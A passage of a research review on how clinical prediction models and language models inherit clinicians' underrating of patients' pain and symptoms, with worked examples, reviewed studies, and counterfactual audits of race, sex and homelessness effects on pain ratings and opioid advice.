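
| Patient's own score | Output for group A | Signed error | Output for group B | Signed error |
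|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 3.7 | −1.3 |
| 8 | 6.6 | −1.4 | 6.1 | −1.9 |
| 9 | 7.4 | −1.6 | 6.9 | −2.1 |
| 10 | 8.2 | −1.8 | 7.7 | −2.3 |

The model underrates pain in both groups, more so as the pain gets worse, and it scores group B half a point lower than group A for the same pain. If the hospital gives a strong painkiller when the output reaches 7, a patient in group A needs a pain score of 8.5 to get it and a patient in group B needs about 9.1. A patient who reports a 9 would therefore get the drug only if they were in group A.

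Tests against the label reveal nothing wrong with this model, as with the nurse who recorded a patient's 8 as a 6. Even a fairness check that compares the model's errors against the label in the two groups finds none in either group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) write in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. But if the hospital also collected $P$ for a modest sample of patients, a simple plot of the model's output against $P$ would reveal both gaps.

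Developers can sometimes choose between patients' own ratings and an observer's. A popular set of 200 videos of people with shoulder pain includes both, and *PainNet* (2025) trained its model on the patients' ratings. However, according to *Automated Facial Pain Assessment Using Dual-Attention CNN*, research on reading pain from faces has largely relied on a scale based on facial movements, such as lowering the brow. A model trained on that scale learns how much pain a face shows, which may be much less than the patient feels.

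### Severe pain and unreliable notes

Now suppose the developer uses patients' own scores as labels, but the model has to predict them from clinicians' notes. The pain levels in the notes are correct on average, but each is too high or too low by a random amount. Patients' average pain is 6, and these random errors account for half of the variance in the notes' pain levels.

A note that reads 9 may describe a patient whose pain is 9, or a patient with milder pain whose note happens to be too high. Patients near 6 are more common than patients at 9, so mistakes of the second kind are frequent. If pain and noise both follow bell curves, the patients whose notes read 9 have an average pain of 7.5. The model therefore learns to predict

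$$6 + 0.5 \times (\text{note} - 6)$$

Patients whose pain really is 9 have notes that average 9, so the model's predictions for them average 7.5. For patients at 3, the predictions average 4.5. These errors of −1.5 and +1.5 cancel out, so the model's average over all patients is correct even though it underrates severe pain.

The 0.5 in the formula is the share of the notes' variance that reflects real differences in pain:

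$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{pain})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{pain}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025) studies how predictions shrink towards the average. It was written for astronomy, but the mathematics applies equally to patients. In Ting's experiments, a neural network with over 4,000 adjustable numbers shrank its predictions as much as a straight-line fit did. More data doesn't reduce the shrinkage either. The first paper in the series, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), shows that predictions shrink less when the model has more inputs that carry overlapping information. In a hospital, these could be several notes by different nurses.

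Patients whose notes record a pain score of 9 have an average true pain of 7.5, so the shrunken predictions are correct on average for them. No other rule based on the notes has a smaller average squared error. Using the recorded score as the prediction would be correct on average for patients whose true pain is 9, but it would double the average squared error across all patients. A hospital might still prefer that if it mainly wants to avoid missing severe pain.

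Consistent errors in the notes do less harm than random ones. If every note puts pain two points too low, a model trained on patients' scores learns to add two. But it cannot recover symptoms that the notes often omit, because a note that doesn't mention fatigue looks the same whether the patient was exhausted or well.

Noise can also create a gap between groups even when clinicians aren't prejudiced. Suppose three quarters of the variance in group B's notes is noise, perhaps because many of these patients don't share a language with the staff. Then $\lambda$ falls to 0.25 for group B. If the model can tell the groups apart, its predictions for patients whose true score is 9 will average 6.75 in group B and 7.5 in group A.

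### Does deleting race or sex help?

In the worked example, deleting the patient's group from the record would remove the group gap if nothing else in the record revealed the group. With equal numbers in each group, the model would give everyone whose pain is 8 a score of 6.35, halfway between 6.6 and 6.1. The general gap would remain −1.65.

Other inputs often reveal the group. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, took nursing notes on more than 57,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York and removed explicit mentions of race. Given one Black and one White patient, their best model could tell which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Nurses also mentioned bruising and redness more often for White patients, possibly because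 they overlooked them on darker skin. After the researchers also removed the 25 most revealing words for each race, accuracy in Boston was still 73%.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess patients' race from redacted notes, and the doctors were right 54% of the time. The researchers conclude that human reviewers would not notice a model relying on race. But on the ten notes the researchers chose for this test, the model was right about four, wrong about four and unsure about two, so it did no better than the doctors.

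Names and vital signs can also reveal race. Dasanaike (2026) found in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* that language models could infer American voters' ethnicity from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

To measure the harm from these clues, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and invented treatment decisions. They made eligible Black patients 30 percentage points less likely to get a treatment than eligible White patients, then trained a model on the redacted notes. The model recommended the treatment to Black patients nearly 10 points less often. When they set the original gap at 10 points, the gap in the model's recommendations was 3 points. Deleting race therefore removed about two thirds of the gap. A model that was better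 at inferring race would probably have kept more of it.

Deletion worked better for sex in a study of emergency triage, where nurses score patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues trained a language model to predict these scores. In American records, its average score was 0.033 points more urgent for men than for women. The researchers then removed the sex field, rewrote the notes in neutral language and retrained the model. The difference fell to 0.0005, and the model's scores matched the nurses' at least as well as before. Sex may be easier to hide than race because much of the evidence for it is in words such as "she" and "his", which a program can find and replace.

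### When the label is the care a patient received

Developers may use a record of the care patients received as the training label, instead of a clinician's rating. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Programs of this type were applied to roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

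The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs did not include race. Patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra help.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If the program had treated equally sick patients equally, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

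The program predicted costs accurately. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to get care, and that distrust or doctors' biases may have contributed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label.

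The researchers then trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. They looked at which people each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

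The number of recorded chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But tests also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure and blood sugar at the same risk score.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

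Doctors could have corrected the original program, because they made many of the final decisions about whom to enrol, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The figure would have been 26.9% if the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

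Extra inputs can make a biased label more harmful. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. Past costs help a model predict future costs, but they can lead it to select patients who use a lot of care rather than those who need it.

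A pain model would have the same problem if its label were whether the patient got a painkiller. A model that accurately predicted what emergency doctors prescribe for broken limbs would reproduce the gap in treatment between Black and White patients who report similar pain. The alternative is to train on patients' own pain scores, as researchers have done with knee X-rays.

### How clinicians' errors could reach language models

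A language model could learn clinicians' errors from the general text it is first trained on, from hospital records used in further training, or from answers and scoring rules that doctors write. The evidence is strongest for hospital records.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained their model on emergency records from Bordeaux, then gave it pairs of records that differed only in the patient's sex. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. In the American records, the figure was 2.2 points. The difference appeared mainly in cases that female nurses had assessed and was close to zero for male nurses. The nurse's sex was one of the model's inputs, so the model probably learned this pattern from the nurses' scores. A smaller model trained only on the Bordeaux records also showed a difference, so one can arise without training on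 general text.

These effects are tiny, averaging about 0.01 points on the five-point scale in Bordeaux. The model also reacted strongly to inconsistent records. When the researchers changed the sex implied by a note's wording but left the sex field alone, the share of scores that became more urgent exceeded the share that became less urgent by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the wording changed from male to female or from female to male. Nobody reassessed the patients, so the study cannot show that the nurses' original scores were wrong.

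Most of the evidence that models learn disparities between groups from general text comes from old models. Researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on Q-Pain, a set of written pain cases, and found that treatment differed by race and sex. Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that this shows a model can learn the disparity from text, not that current models have it. Developers now train models further to respond carefully to questions that mention race or sex.

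Newer models differ in which sex they favour. When *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped patients' sex in triage cases, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured men over women about twice as often as the reverse, while Nemotron-3-Super favoured women slightly more often. If the models had simply absorbed one bias from medical writing, one might expect them all to favour the same sex. The idea that general text teaches models to underrate everyone's symptoms remains conjecture. To test this, researchers would have to change the training text and see whether the model's ratings change.

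The idea that models pick up errors through doctors' scoring rules is also conjecture. In OpenAI's HealthBench test, doctors write criteria for a good answer to a health question, and another model checks whether an answer meets them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of these criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Researchers judge the automatic graders by how well they agree with doctors. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a method for building clinical language models, the grader scored 0.698 for agreement with doctors, compared with 0.672 for doctors' agreement with one another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, also uses agreement between doctors as the reference point.

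If the doctors' criteria gave too little weight to symptoms, a model trained to score well on them would do the same. But these studies use the criteria to test models, and none measures whether the criteria undervalue symptoms. Training on the criteria could even have the opposite effect, because doctors have more time to think about a patient's pain when writing criteria than in a busy clinic.

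### When would a model not copy the errors?

Apart from using patients' own scores as labels, several conditions would prevent some or all of the copying:

- **The errors in the labels are random.** Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if labels differ from the truth only by independent noise, inputs that help predict the label generally help predict the truth as well. Clinicians' ratings of symptoms do not meet this condition, because they are too low much more often than too high.
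- **Most clinicians are right, and the developer minimises absolute error.** A model trained this way learns the middle label rather than the average. If five nurses rate a pain of 8 as 8, 8, 8, 5 and 4, the average is 6.6 but the middle rating is 8. This doesn't help with symptoms that most clinicians underrate.
- **The model cannot tell the groups apart.** This prevents only the group gap. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers mislabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained models on the medical images. Accuracy fell significantly only where models could easily distinguish the groups, with a score of at least 0.9 on the measure that gave Adam's team 0.83. Adam's simulation still passed on a third of the gap, so a score below 0.9 does not guarantee safety.
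- **The developer can measure the clinicians' error and reverse it.** In the worked example, an output of 6.6 for group A converts back to (6.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 8. Group B needs its own formula, so the hospital must know who belongs to it. No formula can recover a symptom that clinicians recorded as absent whether it was mild or severe.
- **The hospital uses the model only to rank patients.** A general gap does no harm if it leaves everyone in the right order. A group gap still does. In the worked example, a group B patient whose pain is 8.5 gets an output of 6.5 and ranks below a group A patient whose pain is 8.

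## Do language models underrate the symptoms patients report?

Language models sometimes underrate patients' symptoms. In the most direct test published by late 2026, GPT-5 read transcripts of clinic visits and scored patients' symptoms lower, on average, than the patients did. It gave no score for most questions because nobody had said anything relevant during the visit. But most of the small models tested on depression interviews rate people as more depressed than they say they are. Language models don't seem to err in one direction as consistently as clinicians do.

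### GPT-5 and recorded clinic visits

*Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (Chen, Mau and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 245 visits to ear, nose and throat specialists. The patients had usually filled in a questionnaire about their voice, cough or swallowing shortly before the visit. Some filled in more than one, for a total of 273. Each questionnaire has ten statements, such as "I cough when I eat", which the patient scores from 0 to 4.

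The researchers gave GPT-5 the transcript of the visit and the ten statements. It had to score each statement from 0 (never) to 4 (always) and quote the words that supported the score. Indirect or ambiguous evidence was enough for a score, but GPT-5 had to leave the statement blank if the transcript contained nothing relevant. The researchers then compared its scores with the patients' own.

GPT-5 left 63% of the 2,730 items blank. On the thousand or so it did score, its scores averaged 0.39 points lower than the patients'. In the table, the average size of error ignores whether a score was too high or too low.

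| Questionnaire | Number completed | Items left blank | Average signed error | Average size of error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 166 | 66% | −0.43 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| Cough | 48 | 67% | −0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Swallowing | 59 | 52% | −0.13 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| All | 273 | 63% | −0.39 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

The kappas for cough and swallowing are almost the same, yet GPT-5 underrated cough about five times as much as swallowing. The two error columns show that scores that were too low account for about 85% of the total error for cough but 57% for swallowing. GPT-5 was often wrong about swallowing, but it was nearly as likely to rate it too high as too low.

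An average error of −0.39 is close to that of clinicians. In Laugsand's cancer study, clinicians' average ratings were 0.28 to 0.58 grades below patients' on a four-grade scale. The symptoms and scales differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

### What patients left unsaid

GPT-5 tended to leave blank the questions about how a symptom affects someone's life, though Chen and colleagues treat this as a loose pattern. On the voice questionnaire, these included questions about feeling handicapped or left out of conversations. The visits more often covered whether other people could hear the patient. GPT-5 usually left most cough items blank, and embarrassment was among those it left blank most often. When discussing swallowing, patients and doctors talked much more often about the effort of swallowing liquids and solids than about pain, the pleasure of eating or going out for meals.

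A throat specialist may not need to ask about embarrassment to choose a treatment, so these gaps don't mean that the visits went badly. But a model given only the transcript has much less information about the patient's quality of life than about how their throat works.

Blanks become a problem when software has to produce a total. Suppose a patient scores 2 on all ten swallowing items, for a total of 20 out of 40. A model scores five of the items at 1.9 each and leaves five blank. The total is 9.5 if the software counts blanks as 0, and 19 if it fills them with the average of the scored items. Neither rule is right for everyone, since some patients don't mention a symptom because they don't have it. The error figures in the table can't show which rule is better, because they cover only the items that GPT-5 scored.

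### Did patients say too little, or did GPT-5 score too low?

One of the researchers spent about 13 hours checking 120 items from 12 questionnaires against the transcripts. An item passed if the transcript contained evidence for its score, or if it was left blank and the transcript didn't contain enough evidence for any score. All 120 items passed, so GPT-5 probably did not often invent evidence or overlook symptoms that patients had clearly described.

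Even so, the scores that passed averaged 0.66 points below the patients' own. The difference for cough was 1.7 points, based on only ten scored items.

The reviewer judged GPT-5's scores and did not score the transcripts independently. This check can't show that GPT-5 chose the best score, because the same words may support several scores. A patient who says that food gets stuck now and then could mean a 1, 2 or 3, and a reviewer who sees that the model gave a 1 may reasonably accept it.

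Chen and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell how much of the underrating came from patients saying less than they felt and how much from GPT-5 scoring cautiously. The first explanation is plausible, because people report more symptoms, and more serious ones, to a computer than face to face. A patient might give the top score to "My coughing problem upsets me" and then tell the doctor that the cough is a bit annoying. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice, and the researchers could not measure how many words the transcription software got wrong.

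Some further evidence suggests that underrating depends on how the patient is interviewed. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) found that models underestimated total symptom scores from open-ended interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia, but were accurate with semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a guide. However, the study compared the models' scores with a psychiatric rating scale rather than a patient questionnaire, and a model that treats an unmentioned symptom as absent would produce the same result.

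A better test would have several people score Chen's transcripts without seeing the patients' or GPT-5's answers. If their scores were also about 0.4 points too low, the information was probably missing from the conversations. If their scores matched the patients', GPT-5 was too cautious.

### Pain in doctors' notes

Researchers have also tried to recover pain scores from doctors' notes, which is easy if the doctor wrote the score down. In *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Extraction of Patient-Reported Pain Outcomes in Osteoarthritis*, Doshi, Batter and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 90B, a model anyone can download, notes on 159 people awaiting a knee replacement. Each person had one note from an internal medicine visit and one from an orthopaedic visit, and had separately rated their pain from 0 to 10.

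The model copied written scores almost perfectly. But 18 of the 133 scores in the internal medicine notes were zeros that the record system had filled in because the patient had not answered. The model flagged most of these, whereas a simpler program would have recorded no pain in 18 people about to have a knee replaced.

For 93 of the 159 patients, the orthopaedic note contained no score, so the model had to estimate one from the wording. A physician did the same for comparison. The table shows how each set of estimates correlated with the patients' own scores, where 1 means both put the patients in the same order and 0 means no relation.

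| Notes without a written score | Model and patients | Physician and patients |
|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine (26) | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Orthopaedic (93) | 0.09 | 0.13 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. Doshi and colleagues correctly conclude that the model performed comparably to physicians, but neither the model's nor the physician's estimates from these notes showed who was in more pain. The correlations also can't show underrating, because subtracting two points from every estimate would leave them unchanged.

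### How a clinician's reading can hide underrating

A model that matches a clinician's rating looks accurate even if the patient reported worse pain, as with the nurse's 6 in the opening example. A physician who reads only a note has less information than that nurse, who saw the patient. Adding more physicians would make the reference rating more consistent but no more accurate, because they would all read the same note.

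This limits what one can learn from Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*. Three psychiatrists and GPT-4o read 77 notes by other psychiatrists and rated each patient's depression on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o agreed closely with the psychiatrists' average (kappa 0.85), rating 22 patients higher than they did and nine lower. But the researchers had no questionnaires from the patients, so if the original psychiatrist left out a symptom, neither GPT-4o nor the three readers could have known about it. GPT-4o's low ratings typically came from notes that described an unremarkable examination and mentioned symptoms only briefly, with phrases such as "low at times", though the patient may have said much more.

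Comparing a model with clinicians can also exaggerate how much the model overrates symptoms. In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 accounts that 43 people with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, had written about their lives. GPT-4's severity scores averaged about 0.7 points out of 10 above those of two experts, although its instructions warned against inflating them. The researchers call this a slight tendency to overestimate, but health professionals usually underrate pain, so GPT-4 may have been closer to what the patients felt. The study can't settle this because the patients did not rate severity on the same scale.

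Clinicians sometimes prefer a model's score even after seeing the patient's own. *DepressLLM* (2025) tested a model on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. The model predicted 0 for people who had scored 5 and 6. Two psychiatrists judged these people normal and approved of the model's answer, commenting that the questionnaire scores probably reflected symptoms unrelated to mood. The psychiatrists may well be right that these people were not depressed, but the PHQ-9 also covers tiredness, sleep and appetite, and a score of 0 means no trouble with any of them.

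### The Veterans Affairs study

In *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, Zhang, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a study under way at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that will compare clinical notes with patients' own answers. It covers 3,725 veterans with chronic pain who completed surveys about how bad their pain was and how much it interfered with their enjoyment of life and general activity.

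The researchers will first have experts mark descriptions of pain in the notes, and test language models against the experts' reading. They will then compare a smaller model's output with the veterans' survey scores. Only this second comparison could show whether the notes themselves understate pain.

The researchers expect final results in the first half of 2027. So far they have reported that a model found at least one of the three topics in 75% of 6,747 notes, and in at least one note for 99% of 260 patients. This suggests that the notes usually mention pain, but it doesn't show that they record its severity accurately.

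The planned model will sort each topic only into severe (7 or more out of 10) and not severe, so it can't show whether a patient's 10 has become a 7. It can show whether severe pain tends to look mild in the notes, if the researchers report how many patients it misclassified in each direction. This matters because they hope the model can eventually replace some surveys.

### Depression scores that are too high

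Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, compared 11 open models' ratings of depression with people's own answers. The 189 participants completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24 that omits the PHQ-9's question on suicidal thoughts, and then took part in an interview. Lin had each model score the interviews in 80 ways, varying the instructions, the answer format and the method of turning answers into a score.

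Nine of the 11 models typically rated people as more depressed than they had reported. The table shows six models, with the median result across each model's 80 versions. A score of 10 or more counts as a positive screen for depression, and 30% of participants scored that high based on their own answers.

| Model | Signed error | Participants the model flagged | Share of positive screens it found |
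|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +7.3 | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | +6.0 | 85% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.0 | 67% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.7 | 33% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4 | 24% | 54% |
| gpt-oss 20B | −0.8 | 14% | 31% |

A small average error can still do a lot of harm. On a 24-point scale, gpt-oss 20B's scores were less than a point too low on average, but the model missed over two thirds of the people who screened positive.

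The three largest models in the study, listed last in the table, all had typical errors within a point of zero. Even the largest had only 21 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Lin had the models answer without reasoning first. Stronger models might do better, but these results can't show that.

Whether a model overrates or underrates symptoms depends partly on its instructions and answer format. When Lin told the models to rate only what participants had explicitly reported, and to count a symptom as absent if it wasn't discussed, the share they flagged typically fell by 27 percentage points. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share by 21 points.

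Talkative participants were also more likely to be flagged than quieter ones with the same PHQ-8 score. If this holds in clinics, quiet patients will tend to get lower ratings than equally depressed patients who talk more.

In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) found that their model underrated some users' depression and overrated others'. The researchers, who work for the maker of the mental health chatbot Ash, trained the model to predict users' self-reported PHQ-9 depression scores from their first week of conversation. Its predictions shrank towards the average, as one would expect when the inputs don't reliably show how people feel. Of 127 users whose answers put them in the severe range, the model placed 76 in a milder one. Of the 29 with minimal symptoms, it rated 28 too high. Across all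 422 test users, it chose too low a range for 132 and too high a range for 107.

Some of those high ratings may be more accurate than the questionnaire scores suggest. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, look for conversations that contradicted the user's questionnaire. It found contradictions for 10% of users overall and 33% of those with minimal scores. A user might report no trouble sleeping and then describe lying awake. People may have rushed through the questionnaire, or admitted more once they started talking.

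Many other studies measure accuracy in ways that can't reveal underrating. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, predicted PHQ-8 scores with an average error of 2.91 points, but that average treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Few studies have examined fatigue separately. Lin correlated the models' ratings of each symptom, including tiredness, with participants' own answers, but a correlation doesn't show whether the ratings were too high or too low.

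In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) tested how well a larger version of gpt-oss could identify depressed patients from 1,108 recorded primary care visits. Given one patient who screened positive on the PHQ-9 and one who did not, the model rated the first as more likely to be depressed 77% of the time. The figure was 74% with only the patient's words and 74% with only the staff's. The model may therefore be picking up signs that the doctor already suspects depression. If so, it would work less well for patients whose depression the doctor has missed, who are the ones a screening tool most needs to find.

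## Do language models rate pain lower for some groups than for others?

Current language models give almost the same pain rating to a case whatever the patient's race or sex. The oldest models tested were slightly more likely to refuse painkillers to some groups than to others. Newer models still change their advice when the patient is homeless, and they recommend less treatment when the wording of a note casts doubt on the patient.

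### How a counterfactual audit works

Most of this evidence comes from counterfactual audits, in which researchers give a model the same case several times, changing only who the patient is. A case about sudden pain from a kidney stone might describe "a 38-year-old White man" in one version and "a 38-year-old Black woman" in the next. Hoffman's experiment with medical trainees was similar, but trainees would recognise a case they had already judged. Researchers can give a model every version of every case if it starts each conversation afresh.

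They don't need to know how much pain the patient is really in. Let $P$ be the patient's own score and $f(x,g)$ the model's rating of a patient with case description $x$ and identity $g$. The difference between the model's signed errors for identities $a$ and $b$ is

$$[f(x,a) - P] - [f(x,b) - P] = f(x,a) - f(x,b)$$

When an audit compares a model's pain ratings between groups, the patient's own score cancels out. This makes the audit easy to run, but it can detect only a gap between groups. A model that rated everyone's pain two points too low would pass.

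### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In *Q-Pain*, Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) used 50 cases written by a clinical expert who judged that the patient in each should get an opioid. They gave each patient one of eight identities, combining four races with two sexes, and a matching first name. They then asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 whether to offer the drug and recorded the probability that each model assigned to "No".

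GPT-3's probability of answering "No" when asked whether to treat the patient averaged 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men. The gap was statistically significant even after correcting for the number of groups compared. However, the probability of "No" never reached 50%, so GPT-3's most likely answer was always to treat the patient. The gap would matter only if software picked answers at random according to these probabilities, in which case GPT-3 would refuse treatment to about 18 more Black women than White men per thousand patients in each group.

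GPT-2 had a different pattern. It mainly put Asian men at a disadvantage, by roughly two to four percentage points compared with Hispanic men.

Three years later, *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024) found no such differences in GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers took 40 real hospital cases of headache and of abdominal, back and muscle or joint pain, and made 12 versions of each to cover every combination of race and sex. Neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or their choice, timing and dose of opioids. Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's.

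Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* presents this result as a sign that language models could reduce bias in pain care. That may be too optimistic, because the study did not measure how much the models' answers vary when they are given the same input again. Without that measurement, it is hard to know how large a difference the study could have missed.

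Deb and Rodman compared models with the 222 trainees from Hoffman's experiment, a human baseline that most audits lack. But Hoffman's paper has been public since 2016, so a model may have learned from it what the experiment was designed to detect.

Some later studies did find bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* tested GPT-4o on questions with a prejudice built in, and graders found bias in about a third of its answers. One question asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to a specialist, given that pain is natural with age. GPT-4o strongly recommended the referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing. Such questions are a harder test than a counterfactual audit, because a model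 can treat every patient alike and still fail to challenge a false premise.

### Homelessness, income and opioids

In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in people with cancer. Each case had 34 versions. One referred to the person only as "patient", and the other 33 added one or more labels for race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. Each model answered ten questions about every version, for a total of 3.4 million answers.

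The models' pain scores were almost identical for every group, but their treatment advice differed. In non-cancer cases, homeless Black patients had 73% higher odds of an opioid recommendation than patients with no group label. The raw percentages are much closer, at 41.0% and 37.7%. Both comparisons can be right, because a label probably changes the recommendation only in borderline cases.

Most of this effect came from homelessness rather than race. Among homeless patients, the odds ratio was 1.73 for Black patients, 1.61 for White patients and 1.64 for patients with no stated race. Gay and lesbian patients also got more opioid recommendations, with odds ratios of 1.31 for those described as Black and 1.21 for those described as White.

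The models also rated homeless patients as riskier. Omar and colleagues combined three ratings into a risk score: the risk of addiction, the risk that the patient was seeking drugs, and how unlikely the patient was to follow medical advice. The score averaged 2.84 for unlabelled patients and 4.27 for homeless ones. Nearly two thirds of the increase came from rating homeless patients as less likely to follow advice. The addiction rating also rose, from 3.38 out of 10 for unlabelled patients to 4.35 for homeless White patients, the highest of any group.

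The models recommended more opioids to the people they rated as most likely to misuse them, which seems odd. Omar and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate homelessness with opioid use, and low income with a risk that justifies withholding opioids. The study did not test this explanation. Low-income patients did have lower odds of an opioid recommendation than unlabelled patients (odds ratio 0.78), but so did middle-income patients (0.72), whom the explanation does not cover.

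The models recommended more opioids for homeless patients, but they were also far more likely to attribute these patients' pain partly to psychological stress. The extra opioids therefore do not show that the models gave more weight to their pain. In cancer cases, the models cited stress for 90% of homeless patients and 71% of unlabelled ones. In non-cancer cases, they cited it for 39% of White patients and 49% of unlabelled ones. A doctor may treat a pain score of 8 differently after reading that stress is contributing to the pain, so a group can be at a disadvantage even when its pain scores are equal.

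Two related audits of emergency cases, neither of them about pain ratings, suggest that this sensitivity to labels is common and has not disappeared in newer models. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a test of nine models on 1,000 cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models' recommendations about how urgently to treat a patient, which tests to run and whether to order a mental health evaluation sometimes changed with the patient's background. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran a smaller version of the test on GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

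### Seventeen models and eight identities

Young and Matthews, who are unrelated to the group behind the 2024 study, published the most thorough audit of pain ratings in November 2026. They compared White men with seven other identities, using the same four races and two sexes as Q-Pain. Some versions of the case stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker, because models may have learned to respond carefully to the word "Black" but not to every other cue to race.

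The study began with a pilot in which six short cases stated the patient's own pain score. The prompt asked each of four models for its own assessment of the patient's true pain, but two models repeated the stated score every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses.

This copying may be good for patients, because the models mostly accepted the patient's own rating, whereas doctors and nurses who could see it still judged the pain to be milder. But an audit can't show whether a model would judge two patients differently if the model copies its rating from the case. Omar's cases also stated the patient's score, which may be why the models' pain scores there hardly varied between groups.

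Young and Matthews therefore replaced the scores with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing. They tested four small models on the six cases, then expanded the audit to 17 models and added the 50 cases from Q-Pain. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several that anyone can download. Some ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations and 58,080 responses.

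The larger audit made 1,386 comparisons with White men, so many that some will look significant by chance. Twenty-five looked significant, but none remained so after a correction across the whole study. A more lenient correction, applied separately to each set of seven comparisons, left six significant. All six favoured Black patients and came from versions that stated the patient's race.

| Model | Patient | Outcome | Difference from White man |
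|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no reasoning | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | Black man | Opioid offered | +10 percentage points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | Black woman | Opioid offered | +10 percentage points |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.16 points |
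| Beam, reasoning | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.17 points |

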